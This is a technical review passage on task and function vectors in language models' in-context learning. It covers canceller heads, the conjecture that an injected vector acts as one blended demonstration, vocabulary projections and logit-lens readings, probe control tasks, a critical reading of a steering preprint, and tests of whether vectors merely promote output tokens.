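Some heads that respond to the demonstrations make the correct answer less likely. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) calls these heads "cancellers" and the heads that support the correct answer "writers". The experiments use three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has four demonstrations, each of which labels a different pair of numbers A or B according to a hidden rule, for example A if their sum exceeds 7. The model must label a fifth pair.

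Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the two labels' logits depended on the demonstrations' labels. Wang then changed the rule while keeping the query the same, and measured whether each head moved the output towards the correct label (a writer) or away from it (a canceller). Across the three models and two families of rules, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each family in which it qualified.

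On 500 new prompts per setting, removing the cancellers raised the correct label's log-probability relative to the other label's by 0.13 to 0.29, while removing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99. In the smallest model, on one rule family, the two effects were almost equal in size. Removing both groups there left the average difference unchanged, so testing all these heads together would have suggested that they did nothing.

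Removing cancellers also improved accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But these models were poor at the tasks to begin with. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, on a task where guessing would give 50%. The effect also depended on the method of ablation. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points.

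Writer heads put 34–52% of their attention on the demonstrations' labels. Canceller heads put 9–17 percentage points less on the labels and more on the punctuation and spacing before the answer. A head's role can change with the task. One group of cancellers supported correct answers when Wang tested it on antonyms.

Despite the paper's title, these are not function-vector heads in Todd and colleagues' sense. Their method ranks heads by how much each one raises the correct answer's probability, so it would not select a head that consistently lowers it. A function vector may therefore omit suppression that occurs when demonstrations are present. Because the ranking averages over tasks, the function vector could also include a head that helps on most tasks but hurts on the one under study.

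### The vector as one representative demonstration

These findings don't establish what the combined vector represents to later layers. Dong and colleagues propose that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration made by combining the original ones. They first called this the "Linear Combination Conjecture", then renamed it the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture in the version published in 2026.

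They derive it in a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from its prompt. Every input x_i is a vector, and its output is y_i = W x_i, where the matrix W is the hidden task and changes from prompt to prompt. The attention is linear, which means that it has no softmax. For a query x, the best single layer of this kind predicts, up to scale,

ŷ = Σ y_i (x_i · x)

The layer weights each demonstration's output in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. The sum of these weighted outputs equals (Σ y_i x_iᵀ) x, so the layer in effect uses the matrix Σ y_i x_iᵀ as its estimate of W.

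To imitate a prompt with arrows, Dong and colleagues write each demonstration as three tokens: x_i, an empty token for the arrow, and y_i. They then examine critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero and training can settle. At these points, the first layer combines each x_i with its y_i and writes the following into each arrow's state:

z = [ α₁ Σ β_i x_i ; α₂ Σ β_i y_i ]

The first half is a weighted sum of the inputs and the second half a weighted sum of the outputs, with the same weights β_i. The two α's only set the scale. Call the sums x̄ and ȳ. After injection into a zero-shot prompt, the model treats z as a single demonstration x̄ → ȳ, and its prediction, again up to scale, is

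ŷ = ȳ (x̄ · x)

The second half of z is enough to make output words appear in a vocabulary projection of the vector. Suppose every English word has a vector e + s, where e is common to all English words and s is specific to that word. Assume also that all these parts are at right angles to each other, that French words lack e, and that a token's score is its dot product with the task vector's output half. With equal weights on "hello" and "thanks", that half is

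ȳ = e + ½ s_hello + ½ s_thanks

"Cat" then scores |e|² and "chien" scores 0, although nothing in ȳ connects "cat" with "chat". "Hello" and "thanks" score somewhat higher than "cat", but the gap shrinks with more demonstrations. English words in a projection are therefore weak evidence that the vector contains the translation rule.

Dong and colleagues also conclude from the conjecture that a task vector cannot represent a two-way mapping, such as changing lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case letters to lower case within one task. The matrix ȳ x̄ᵀ has rank one, so it turns every query into a multiple of the same vector, ȳ. The query affects only the size and sign of the multiple.

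To see why, represent "a" as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1), with the demonstrations a → A and A → a. With both demonstrations in the prompt, the estimated matrix is

A aᵀ + a Aᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

This matrix swaps the two entries of a vector, so it gives the right answer for both letters. Now blend the demonstrations into one with equal weights. Both the stand-in input and the stand-in output are (½, ½), and the prediction is (¼, ¼) for either query. The model can tell that the answer is some form of the letter but has no information about its case. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the stand-in is (0.8, 0.2) → (0.2, 0.8):

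- For "a", the prediction is 0.8 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.16, 0.64), so the model correctly answers "A".
- For "A", the prediction is 0.2 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.04, 0.16), so the model wrongly answers "A" again.

No choice of non-negative weights gets both answers right. A negative weight could rank both answers correctly for this one letter, but not for a whole alphabet, because a rank-one matrix can produce at most two different top answers.

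Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations. For the two-way tasks, they put both directions in the same prompt. The table compares the model's accuracy when the demonstrations are in the prompt with its accuracy when a state is injected.

| Task | Forward: demonstrations / vector | Reverse: demonstrations / vector | Two-way: demonstrations / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
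| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| English to Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% |
| Present to past tense | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |

The result for letter case is the clearest, because the model did the two-way task perfectly with demonstrations but reached only 55% with the vector. It usually produced the right letter in the wrong case, as one would expect from the example with equal weights. The other rows are harder to interpret, since accuracy with demonstrations also fell on the two-way tasks, from almost 100% to 52% for past tenses.

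This experiment supports a looser version of the conjecture than the mathematics describes. A rank-one matrix could not convert 26 different letters to upper case even in one direction, yet the injected vector did so with 91% accuracy. Copying and antonyms also worked as two-way tasks. Dong and colleagues explain these exceptions by noting that a rank-one matrix can map x to itself or to −x, but their proof covers only one pair of vectors, not a whole vocabulary. LLaMA must have used knowledge in its later layers that the linear model lacks. A single real demonstration such as "a → A" can prompt a language model to apply a rule it already knows, but it doesn't show that upper-case letters should change too, which could be a simpler explanation for the failure on two-way tasks. The failure could also arise if the vector only promotes output words, because the output space of a two-way task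 includes both cases or both languages.

If a task vector literally stands in for a demonstration, it should also be about as useful as one real demonstration. This was true in the small linear transformers and, for factual tasks, in LLaMA 13B, where injecting a vector into a zero-shot prompt gave 68.8% accuracy and one ordinary demonstration gave 69.5%. On grammatical tasks, however, the vector reached 85.2% and one demonstration only 56.2%, so the stand-in would have to be much better than a typical demonstration. Dong and colleagues also injected separate vectors at every arrow of prompts with real demonstrations, expecting these to act as several demonstrations. This improved two-way tasks by only 1.3 to 2.1 points over injection at the last arrow alone.

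### The vector as a code for a latent task

A task vector might instead identify which task the model should do, without resembling a demonstration. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides in-context learning into two steps. The model first infers the latent task, such as finding the first noun in a sentence, and encodes that task in its activations. It then decodes the answer with a procedure that depends on this encoding.

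Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on synthetic tasks and found that as it learned to represent different tasks separately, it also developed the procedures for carrying them out. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, they found that how well the activations distinguished tasks predicted how well the model performed them. They also tracked this pattern through the training of OLMo-7B. Fine-tuning earlier layers could improve both the encoding and the performance more than fine-tuning later ones, which suggests that inferring the task sometimes limits performance. The correlation between encoding and performance does not establish that later layers use the encoding, but injection experiments provide separate evidence that such states can affect the answer.

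The weighted sum in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* could come from either a blended demonstration or a task code. For an idealised model with one attention layer and two possible tasks, the paper proves that in the best solution, every demonstration that identifies the task contributes a vector that depends only on the task, and ambiguous demonstrations receive less attention. The resulting vector is a weighted sum of contributions from single demonstrations, yet it contains no blended input or output. The proof does not show that language models learn this solution.

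A more demanding version of this account holds that the vector encodes a posterior, meaning the probability of each task t after seeing the demonstrations S:

P(t | S) ∝ P(t) Π P(y_i | x_i, t)

Suppose the only candidate tasks are copying and giving the past tense. "Let → let" is equally probable under both, so it leaves their relative odds unchanged, while "make → made" rules out copying. This is consistent with the small weights on ambiguous demonstrations in Gemma. But if the vector encodes a posterior, it should also differ between evidence that favours one task by three to one and evidence that leaves the odds even, and later layers should use that difference. Han and colleagues found clearly separated vectors for different tasks, but these could encode either the probabilities or only the most likely task.

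The accounts lead to different expectations about what changes the vector:

| Account | Prediction | Evidence from toy models | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative demonstration | The vector contains blended inputs as well as outputs, and fails when one example cannot show the whole task | The exact formula for the blend, in linear transformers | Failure on most two-way tasks, and larger weights on later demonstrations |
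| A code for the latent task | Different demonstrations of a task lead to similar vectors, and performance depends on having a procedure for that code | Encoding and decoding develop together during training | Better-separated tasks go with better performance |
| A posterior over tasks | The vector changes gradually with the strength of the evidence | The formula gives a prediction, but separated task codes do not test it | Small weights on ambiguous demonstrations fit, but do not establish, this account |

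Two-way tasks do not prove the first account, because a model could in principle have a single code for "swap the case" that works in both directions when injected. LLaMA swapped case perfectly with demonstrations but not with an injected state, which indicates that the state at one arrow lacked something the full prompt provided. The missing information may be spread over several positions. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They studied 3,096 tasks in Llama 3 8B and found that complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

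## Reading a task vector as vocabulary tokens

The unembedding normally turns a model's final state into one score per token, but a researcher can apply it to any vector with the same number of entries. Applying it to a task vector gives a ranked list of tokens, which may hint at what the vector contains. This operation is called a vocabulary projection:

p = softmax(W_U Norm(v))

Here v is the task vector, Norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. The calculation doesn't involve a query, so a vector's projection is the same whether it later helps to translate "chat" or "chien".

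Suppose a model has two-dimensional states, a four-token vocabulary, and RMSNorm without a learned scale. The projection of v = (7, 1) goes as follows.

1. Compute the root mean square of the entries: √((7² + 1²) / 2) = 5.
2. Divide by it: Norm(v) = (1.4, 0.2).
3. Multiply the result by each token's row of W_U to get the logits.
4. Apply the softmax to get probabilities.

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
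|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.0 | 52% |
| hello | (2, 0) | 2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.8 | 43% |
| chien | (0, 1) | 0 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 3% |
| merci | (0, −1) | 0 × 1.4 − 1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 2% |

The English words rank highest because both v and their rows have a large first entry. The probabilities themselves mean little, because the normalisation removes the vector's length. Doubling v to (14, 2) would give exactly the same table, but injecting a vector twice as long can change the model's answer.

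The same calculation on an ordinary hidden state is known as the logit lens, a name from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. It gives the model's next-token prediction as it would be if the remaining layers did nothing. At the last layer no layers remain, so the logit lens there is the model's actual output. Researchers studying task vectors use the calculation in three places:

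- On the vector itself, it gives the tokens that the vector would raise if it went straight to the unembedding.
- On the states of a zero-shot run, it indicates whether the model is already approaching the right answer without help.
- On the states of a run after injection, it indicates whether the answer appears there, and at which layer.

These uses can overlap. Hendel and colleagues inject a complete hidden state, so projecting their vector is the same as applying the logit lens to the run it came from. The list may therefore include tokens that relate only to the dummy query in that run.

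### The first token lists

Hendel and colleagues projected their vectors in three models. The table shows the top ten tokens for French–English translation and each model's accuracy on that task.

| Model | Top ten tokens | Accuracy with demonstrations | Accuracy with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Mason, gram, immer, Santi, latin, utter, Span, Conc, English, equivalent | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-J | other, name, the, true, is, social, s, active, time, car | 76% | 66% |
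| Pythia 12B | in, and, m, d, a, or, out, the, t, o | 80% | 68% |

The next ten tokens for LLaMA include "engl", "translate" and "grammar", but also "ulo", "Wiel" and "ML". Words such as "English" and "translate" never appeared in the prompt, which Hendel and colleagues take as support for the view that the vector carries information about the task's meaning. But the vector with the most suggestive list gave the lowest accuracy, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The Pythia vector worked although its list contains only letters and common short words, which shows that a vector can work without a readable projection.

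Other tasks give clearer lists. For capitals, the LLaMA list includes "Paris", "capital", "cities", "Madrid" and "London", along with less relevant tokens such as "its" and "Conc". For turning verbs into their "-ing" form, GPT-J's top 20 tokens are all "-ing" forms, starting with "getting", "storing" and "working".

Todd and colleagues did the same with function vectors. The accuracies below are for zero-shot prompts with the vector injected.

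| Task | Top five tokens | Accuracy with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | 83.2% |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | 70.5% |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | 48.2% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | 47.0% |
| English to French | masc, embr, è and two stray symbols | 44.7% |
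| Present to past | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed | 19.7% |

The researchers describe the French list as nonsense and the antonym list as words that evoke reversal. Most of the other lists contain possible answers. A list's readability is a poor guide to how well its vector works, since the past-tense vector has a perfect list of past-tense verbs but worked less than half as often as the French one.

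Two of their additional tasks are more extreme cases. The vector for naming an athlete's sport gives "basketball", "football", "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis", and the one for classifying sentiment gives "positive", "negative" and "neutral". Yet both tasks are among the four on which function vectors had little effect in GPT-J, so a vector can have an ideal projection and still fail to induce the task.

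### Descriptions, answers and noise

The tokens in these lists fall roughly into task descriptions, members of the output space, and noise.

Task descriptions are words like "translate", "preceding" and "negate". They suggest that the vector is associated with the idea of the task, and simple copying can't explain them if they never appeared in the demonstrations. But they aren't answers, so a higher logit for "translate" doesn't make an answer like "cat" more likely and, if anything, makes it less likely. This information is useful only if later layers respond to it, which the projection doesn't test.

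Direct promotion predicts output-space tokens, such as capitals for the capitals task. Finding these tokens doesn't establish direct promotion, because they could also be left over from the demonstrations' outputs, whether or not later layers use them. The lists also tend to be broader than the task. GPT-J's list for capitals in Hendel and colleagues' paper includes Chicago and Philadelphia, so it fits "city" better than "capital". Because the list is the same for every query, it can't show whether the vector makes the model connect France with Paris.

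A noisy token list shows only that the vector doesn't strongly raise any recognisable group of tokens when projected through the unembedding. Some of the noise may have little to do with the task. In LLaMA 13B, "Conc" appears in the lists for both French–English translation and capitals, and "gram" in the lists for both translation and "-ing" forms. Tokens shared by unrelated tasks could come from the common prompt format, or from something present in most states at that layer. Subtracting the average vector over many tasks before projecting should remove them.

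Some tokens fit more than one category. In French-to-English translation, "English" describes the target language, but it is also an English word and so a possible answer.

### What a projection leaves out

A vocabulary projection covers only the direct path from the vector to the output. Injecting a vector into GPT-J at layer 9 also changes the input to the 19 layers that follow. In one example from Todd and colleagues, with the query "South Africa", injecting the capitals vector raised the log-probabilities of "London", "Moscow" and "Paris", which are in its projection, by only 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0. The largest increases were 4.7 for "Pret", the beginning of "Pretoria", and 4.2 for "Johannes". In another example, with the query "wolf", the French vector raised "lou", the beginning of "loup", by 6.3 and lowered "masc" by 0.6. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often the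 projection misses the main effect.

Early layers may also store information in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. Suppose the invented model's states had a third entry, and every row of W_U had a zero there. A large third entry in a task vector would not favour any token in the projection, but an attention head in the next layer could still give that entry a large weight. Early states mainly serve as input to later layers, so they need not be in a form the unembedding can use. Even in ordinary runs, the logit lens often gives poor results at early layers.

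The normalisation causes another problem, because the model learned it for complete states. A mean difference between two sets of states lacks whatever the sets share, and can be very short. The normalisation scales it up to the usual length, so even a vector that is mostly random variation produces a confident-looking list of tokens. In some models, the normalisation also adds a learned shift, which contributes tokens that don't come from v.

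When a researcher injects the same vector, the size of its contribution to each logit depends on the state that receives it. Suppose the researcher adds v = (7, 1) to a final state of (0, 16), giving (7, 17), which has a root mean square of 13. The vector then contributes (2 × 7 + 1 × 1) / 13, or about 1.2, to the logit of "cat", compared with 3.0 in the projection. The order of the tokens by contribution is the same in both cases.

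Picking out meaningful tokens by eye also invites selective reading. A determined reader could find French in the list that Todd and colleagues call nonsense, because "masc" is a dictionary abbreviation for masculine nouns and "embr" could begin "embrasser" (to kiss). But "masc" also appears in their list for English–Spanish translation, so it is not specific to French. It is safer to choose the relevant words in advance and count how many appear in the list, to compare that count with those for other tasks' vectors, or to ask people to guess the task from the list alone.

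### Tuned lenses and control tasks

A tuned lens tries to correct for differences between the coordinates that different layers use. For each layer l, the researcher trains a map

T_l(h) = A_l h + b_l

so that the translated state, or the prediction it leads to, resembles the one at the last layer. The final normalisation and the unembedding then turn T_l(h) into a list of tokens. If an early layer kept in its second entry what the unembedding expects in the first, a suitable matrix A_l could swap them. Belrose and colleagues introduced the method in 2023.

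Another option is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the right answer from hidden states. A probe can use information in any direction, but its success is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned part of the task. It may also do well just by learning which answers are common.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher trains an identical probe on the same states after randomly reassigning the answers to the inputs, then computes

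selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that is 88% accurate on the real task and 93% accurate on the control has a selectivity of −5 points. Its high accuracy is no evidence that the states contain the right answer for each input. Even high selectivity shows only that the states contain the information, not that the model uses it.

### A test on 12 tasks and six models

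In the preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) applies all of these tools to task vectors. The study covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, English–Spanish translation, past tenses, first letters and the colours of objects. The models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Each task has eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". For every template and layer, Nadaf computed a mean difference from 15 queries, with five demonstrations each, and added it to the final-position state of other zero-shot prompts. The reported steering accuracy is the best result across all layers and scales from 0.5 to 5.

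Steering worked well on many tasks. Averaged over templates, accuracy was 82–98% for past tenses, 85–100% for plurals and 80–91% for Spanish. Steering mostly failed to reverse the spelling of a word or the sentiment of a phrase. Vectors also transferred between templates, often with little loss. In the base Llama model, accuracy on plurals rose from 84.5% on the original template to 88.7% on others, while accuracy on Spanish fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. Once the task was known, the similarity in direction between two templates' vectors barely helped predict transfer, explaining at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance.

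Nadaf then projected the vectors and measured what share of the top 50 tokens matched any correct answer in the task's dataset. The average for each model was between 0.3% and 3.5%. Even vectors with over 90% steering accuracy gave tokens such as "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". The first-letter task was a partial exception, as about 82% of its tokens in base Llama were single characters. That figure must come from a looser measure, because one task at 82% would by itself raise a 12-task average to about 7%, but base Llama's average was 0.4%.

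Nadaf concludes from these lists that the vectors encode "computational instructions" which later layers carry out, and do not point towards answers. The lists make it unlikely that the vectors work by directly pushing a few answers to the top, but they are weaker evidence against a small boost to the whole output space. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so hundreds of possible answers could all rise relative to other tokens without any of them reaching the top 50. The match count is also strict, because a past-tense verb outside the dataset of 90 counts as a miss. The colour task has only about eight different answers, which limits its score to roughly 16% (8 of 50) unless several tokens spell the same colour. A better test would compare the average logit of all output-space tokens with that of other tokens.

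Transfer between templates is also inconclusive. It suggests that a vector doesn't depend on one prompt format, but a vector that only promoted Spanish words could transfer just as well.

### Can a model be steered to an answer that its states don't show?

The preprint's main result compares steering accuracy with the logit lens on zero-shot runs. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens revealed the answer but steering failed. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, the lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the right token was among the top ten for more than 10% of queries, and steering did if its accuracy was above 10%.

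| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

In ten cases, steering worked even though the answer was almost never in the lens's top ten at any layer. For capitals in base Llama, the best template reached 88% with a vector injected at layer 4, while the answer was in the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, the figures were 96% and 4.7%. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vectors act through parts of the state that the unembedding cannot decode.

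The balance of ten to three depends on how steering is scored. The preprint defines success by the average over the eight templates, but its counts match its tables only if the best template is used. For example, base Llama's result for hypernyms (naming the category to which something belongs) counts as a success although its average is 8.5%. Under the stated rule, the same tables give nine cases where only steering succeeds and eight where only the lens does. Three of those eight come from the sentiment task, where the lens had to choose between two options and a 10% threshold means little. Even without them, five of the expected cases remain, so such cases are not nearly absent.

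The preprint also states that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task and model. Its table has exceptions, such as English–Spanish translation in base Mistral, where the lens reached 100% and steering 92%.

A more basic problem is that the lens readings come from runs without the vector. Base Llama gave the right capital on only 8% of zero-shot prompts, so it's not surprising that the lens rarely showed the answer in those runs. We can't tell from these readings whether the answer would become readable after the vector is injected.

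#### Stronger decoders

Nadaf used a tuned lens to check whether the answers were present in different coordinates. This check covered 14 cases in which only steering worked, instead of ten, and Nadaf doesn't explain the difference. The tuned lens raised only one of the 14 above the threshold, the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Llama, which rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

This tuned lens could only scale and shift each entry of the state separately, so it couldn't swap or combine entries. This restriction weakens the negative result, because the answer could be in a rotated form that the lens can't recover, though Nadaf argues that it makes the result stronger. The lens changed Gemma's states less than those of the other models, which Nadaf takes as a sign that they were already close to the unembedding's coordinates. It may also have changed them less because they needed a correction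 it couldn't make.

The next check was a probe with two layers, trained on 80% of each task's inputs and tested on the rest. It recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, with a selectivity of at least 5 points. These are the other five, which Nadaf describes as invisible to every decoder in the study:

| Model and task | Right answer in probe's top ten | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base, object colour | 82.4% | 88.2% |
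| Gemma instruct, object colour | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Mistral instruct, object colour | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Llama base, first letter | 33.1% | 30.9% |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 4.9% | 4.2% |

With about eight colours and ten guesses, a probe can list every colour each time, so both the real and control scores will be high whether or not the state contains the object's colour. The control task prevented a false positive here, but this version of the test would almost certainly fail to detect the colour even if the state contained it.

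The synonym result has a different weakness. If most inputs have their own answer, the probe must predict tokens at test time that were never correct during training. The results for capitals suggest that it often can't. In base Gemma, the right capital was in the logit lens's top ten for 93.3% of queries, but the probe scored 0% at every layer tested. The probe's failure to predict an answer therefore can't establish that the answer is absent.

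#### The first token and the whole answer

The two accuracies in the main comparison also measure different things. Lens accuracy counted only the first token of the expected answer, at the last position of the prompt. Steering accuracy counted the answer anywhere in the generated text, which could be up to five tokens long for most tasks. If the model continues "The capital of France is" with "the city of Paris", steering is scored as correct, but the lens should show "the" at the last position and might not show "Paris" at all.

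The mismatch is visible at the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token. If the expected token came first in 88% of outputs, it would be in the lens's top ten for at least 88% of prompts. After Nadaf injected the capitals vector into base Llama, the expected token was in the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer, with any template. Unless these readings used different settings from the successful runs, most of the answers counted as correct must have come later in the text or as a different token from the one checked with the lens.

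The first-letter task shows the same discrepancy without any steering. Base Llama scored 17% on zero-shot prompts, but the lens reading was 0% at every layer, including the last. The instruction-tuned Gemma scored 41%, with a lens reading of 8.1%. The lens test used a bare letter such as "A" as the correct answer, but a model that writes the letter after a space usually produces a different token, " A". This mismatch could also explain the probe's best result. Near the end of the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe identified the first letter for 91.2% of queries, compared with 34.6% on the control task. Nadaf attributes this to nonlinear encoding, but the probe may just have learned to label states that produce " A" as "A".

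The steering score for first letters may also be too generous. An answer counts as correct if the expected letter appears in the generated text, apparently regardless of case, so repeating the query "apple" would count as a correct answer of "A". The instruction-tuned Gemma scored only 15% with five demonstrations but averaged 75% with the vector. Choosing the best layer and scale could explain part of that gap, but such a large advantage over the demonstrations suggests that the score partly measures something else.

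### Readings after injection

Lens readings from runs that contain the vector are more relevant to the argument. Nadaf compared them with readings from zero-shot runs and found an apparent difference between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, injecting the colour vector raised the share of queries with the right token in the top ten from 1.2% to 91.8%, and for antonyms the increase reached 100 percentage points. In Llama and Gemma, the readings hardly changed on the tasks where only steering had worked. On the first-letter task in base Llama, the highest reading after injection was 3.5%.

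Nadaf proposes that the vectors work through two mechanisms. Under this proposal, the vectors in Mistral write information about the answer in a form that the unembedding can decode, while those in Llama and Gemma change where attention heads attend or how MLPs respond, without making the answer decodable from the intermediate states.

The division between model families is less clear when they are compared on the same task. For capitals, the reading rose by at most 7.8 points in the instruction-tuned Mistral and never exceeded 7.8% in base Llama. Llama's readings must also have changed on other tasks, because the size of the largest change per task correlated strongly with steering accuracy (0.84 in the base Llama and 0.82 in the instruction-tuned one). The contrast with Mistral comes largely from looking at the tasks that had low lens readings to begin with.

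Nadaf also cites activation patching experiments as support. Copying states between runs with vectors from different templates restored the right output in 28–30% of trials in Llama, 18–22% in Mistral and 10–21% in Gemma, averaged over layers. Mistral's rates lie between those of Llama and Gemma, the two families that are supposed to share a mechanism, so these figures don't support the proposed grouping.

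The difference in lens readings could instead come from how the models write their answers. If Mistral gives the answer immediately after injection while Llama begins with a few other words, only Mistral's answer will show up at the last position of the prompt. The families' tokenisers also treat the space before a word differently, which could lead a researcher to check the lens output for the wrong token in one family but not another.

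A fairer comparison would apply the lens at the position just before the answer. If Llama outputs "the city of Paris", that position is "of", where the last layer has to favour "Paris". The earlier layers at that position would show whether the answer becomes readable gradually, as Nadaf reports for Mistral, or only at the last layer.

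## Does promoting output tokens explain the effect?

Lens readings can show when an answer becomes readable, but not why it gets the top score. A vector might make "cat" the top answer by raising the scores of all English words, or by making the model translate the French word "chat". To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how the scores of several possible answers change across queries.

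### Three hypotheses

Let h(x) be the final state at the last position of a zero-shot run on query x, and let h(x) + u(x) be the final state after injection. The term u(x) contains everything the injection changed, including the vector itself and its effects on the outputs of later layers. The hypotheses make different claims about u(x):

- Direct promotion: u(x) = v for every query. The task vector v passes through the residual stream to the unembedding and raises output-space tokens there. Its effects on later layers don't matter for the answer.
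- Indirect promotion: u(x) = u for every query, where u is not v. Later layers turn the task vector into a boost for output-space tokens, and the boost is the same for every query.
- Query-specific computation: u(x) varies with the query and raises the right answer g(x) relative to the other members of the output space.

In a real model, u(x) can have one part that is the same for all queries and another that varies. Even a small varying part may decide which English word ranks first. The definitions also fit added vectors better than replaced states, because replacing a state is enough to make u(x) depend on the query.

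Both kinds of promotion make a prediction about the gap between two tokens' logits. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token t is

z_t(x) = w_t · h(x) / s(x)

Here w_t is the token's row of the unembedding, multiplied by the normalisation's learned scale, and s(x) is the root mean square of h(x). Let G(x) = z_a(x) − z_b(x) be the gap between tokens a and b, and mark values after injection with a prime. If u is the same for every query, then

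s′(x) G′(x) − s(x) G(x) = (w_a − w_b) · u

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so promotion changes the logit gap between two given tokens by the same amount for every query, apart from rescaling by the final normalisation. The same holds for standard normalisation once we subtract the constant contribution of its learned shift from each logit.

If the boost is equal for a and b, the right-hand side is zero and G′(x) = (s(x) / s′(x)) G(x). Both divisors are positive, so the gap can shrink or grow but can't change sign, and a uniform boost to English words therefore never changes their order.

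| Hypothesis | Vocabulary projection of v | Order within the output space |
|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | Should favour the output space | A uniform boost leaves it unchanged |
| Indirect promotion | May be unreadable | A uniform boost leaves it unchanged |
| Query-specific computation | May be unreadable | The right answer moves up, whichever word it is |

Direct promotion also implies that a vector would work about equally well at any layer, including the last. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose almost all their effect when injected in late layers. This is evidence against direct promotion but not against indirect promotion.

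### When a uniform boost is enough

Suppose a vector adds 2 to the logit of every English word and has no other effect. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out rescaling.

| Query | Token | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat → | chien | 5 | 5 |
| chat → | cat | 4 | 6 |
| chat → | dog | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| pain → | vin | 5 | 5 |
| pain → | wine | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| pain → | bread | 3 | 5 |

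For "chat", the model's answer changes from "chien" to the correct "cat", although the vector contains no instruction to translate. "Cat" was already 1.5 points ahead of "dog", so the boost only had to raise it above "chien". For "pain" (bread), the same boost produces "wine". A larger boost wouldn't help, because it would raise both words equally and leave "wine" half a point ahead of "bread".

Uniform promotion therefore succeeds whenever the right answer already ranks highest in its output space. If the right English word ranks above all other English words on 80 out of 100 zero-shot queries, a strong enough equal boost to every English word will give 80% accuracy and would look like a successful translation vector. To judge a vector's accuracy, one needs to know how often the zero-shot model would be right if it could choose only from the output space.

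This comparison is more complicated if the vector boosts some words more than others. If it gave "bread" 2.6 points and other English words 2, "bread" would be the top answer for "pain". "Wine" could still be the top answer for "vin" if it led "bread" by more than 0.6 points in the zero-shot run. Fixed boosts can therefore correct for words that the model generally underrates, but they can't make it favour "bread" over "wine" for one query and "wine" over "bread" for another unless the zero-shot scores already differed between those queries.

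### Abilities the model already has

The best argument for promotion is that task vectors mostly bring out abilities the model already has. A vector with a few thousand entries is unlikely to contain a French dictionary, and GPT-J does not learn new capitals when the vector is injected. If the zero-shot state already connects "France" more closely with "Paris" than with "Rome", promoting city tokens in general may be enough to make the model answer "Paris".

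Nadaf's results fit this view. Across the six models, zero-shot accuracy on a task correlated with steering accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87. For hypernyms, steering accuracy reached 90.2% in base Gemma but 8.5% in base Llama, so success depended on the model as well as the kind of task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing capabilities and don't add new ones.

But query-specific computation needs existing knowledge too. A vector that made later layers look up a country's capital would fail on countries whose capitals the model didn't know. Nadaf's zero-shot prompts also name the task, so accuracy on them measures whether the model can do the task when asked. Promotion requires the right capital to rank above the other capitals without any mention of the task, which this accuracy doesn't measure.

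Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, measured this more closely by checking how the right answer ranks among a task's possible answers. They trained two vectors per task and added them to the embeddings of tokens in the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They added the "readout vector" to the final prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, and the "context vector" to most of the other tokens, such as those of the question. They ran the rank test on Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, using 1,000 prompts each from VQAv2 and OK-VQA, two sets of questions about images.

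Without either vector, the correct answer's first token often already ranked highest among the first tokens of the task's answers, but the model almost never generated it. Instead, the model usually started with something that wasn't an answer. Adding the readout vector alone was enough to make it answer. This resembles the "chat" example, where "cat" ranks highest among the English words but below "chien".

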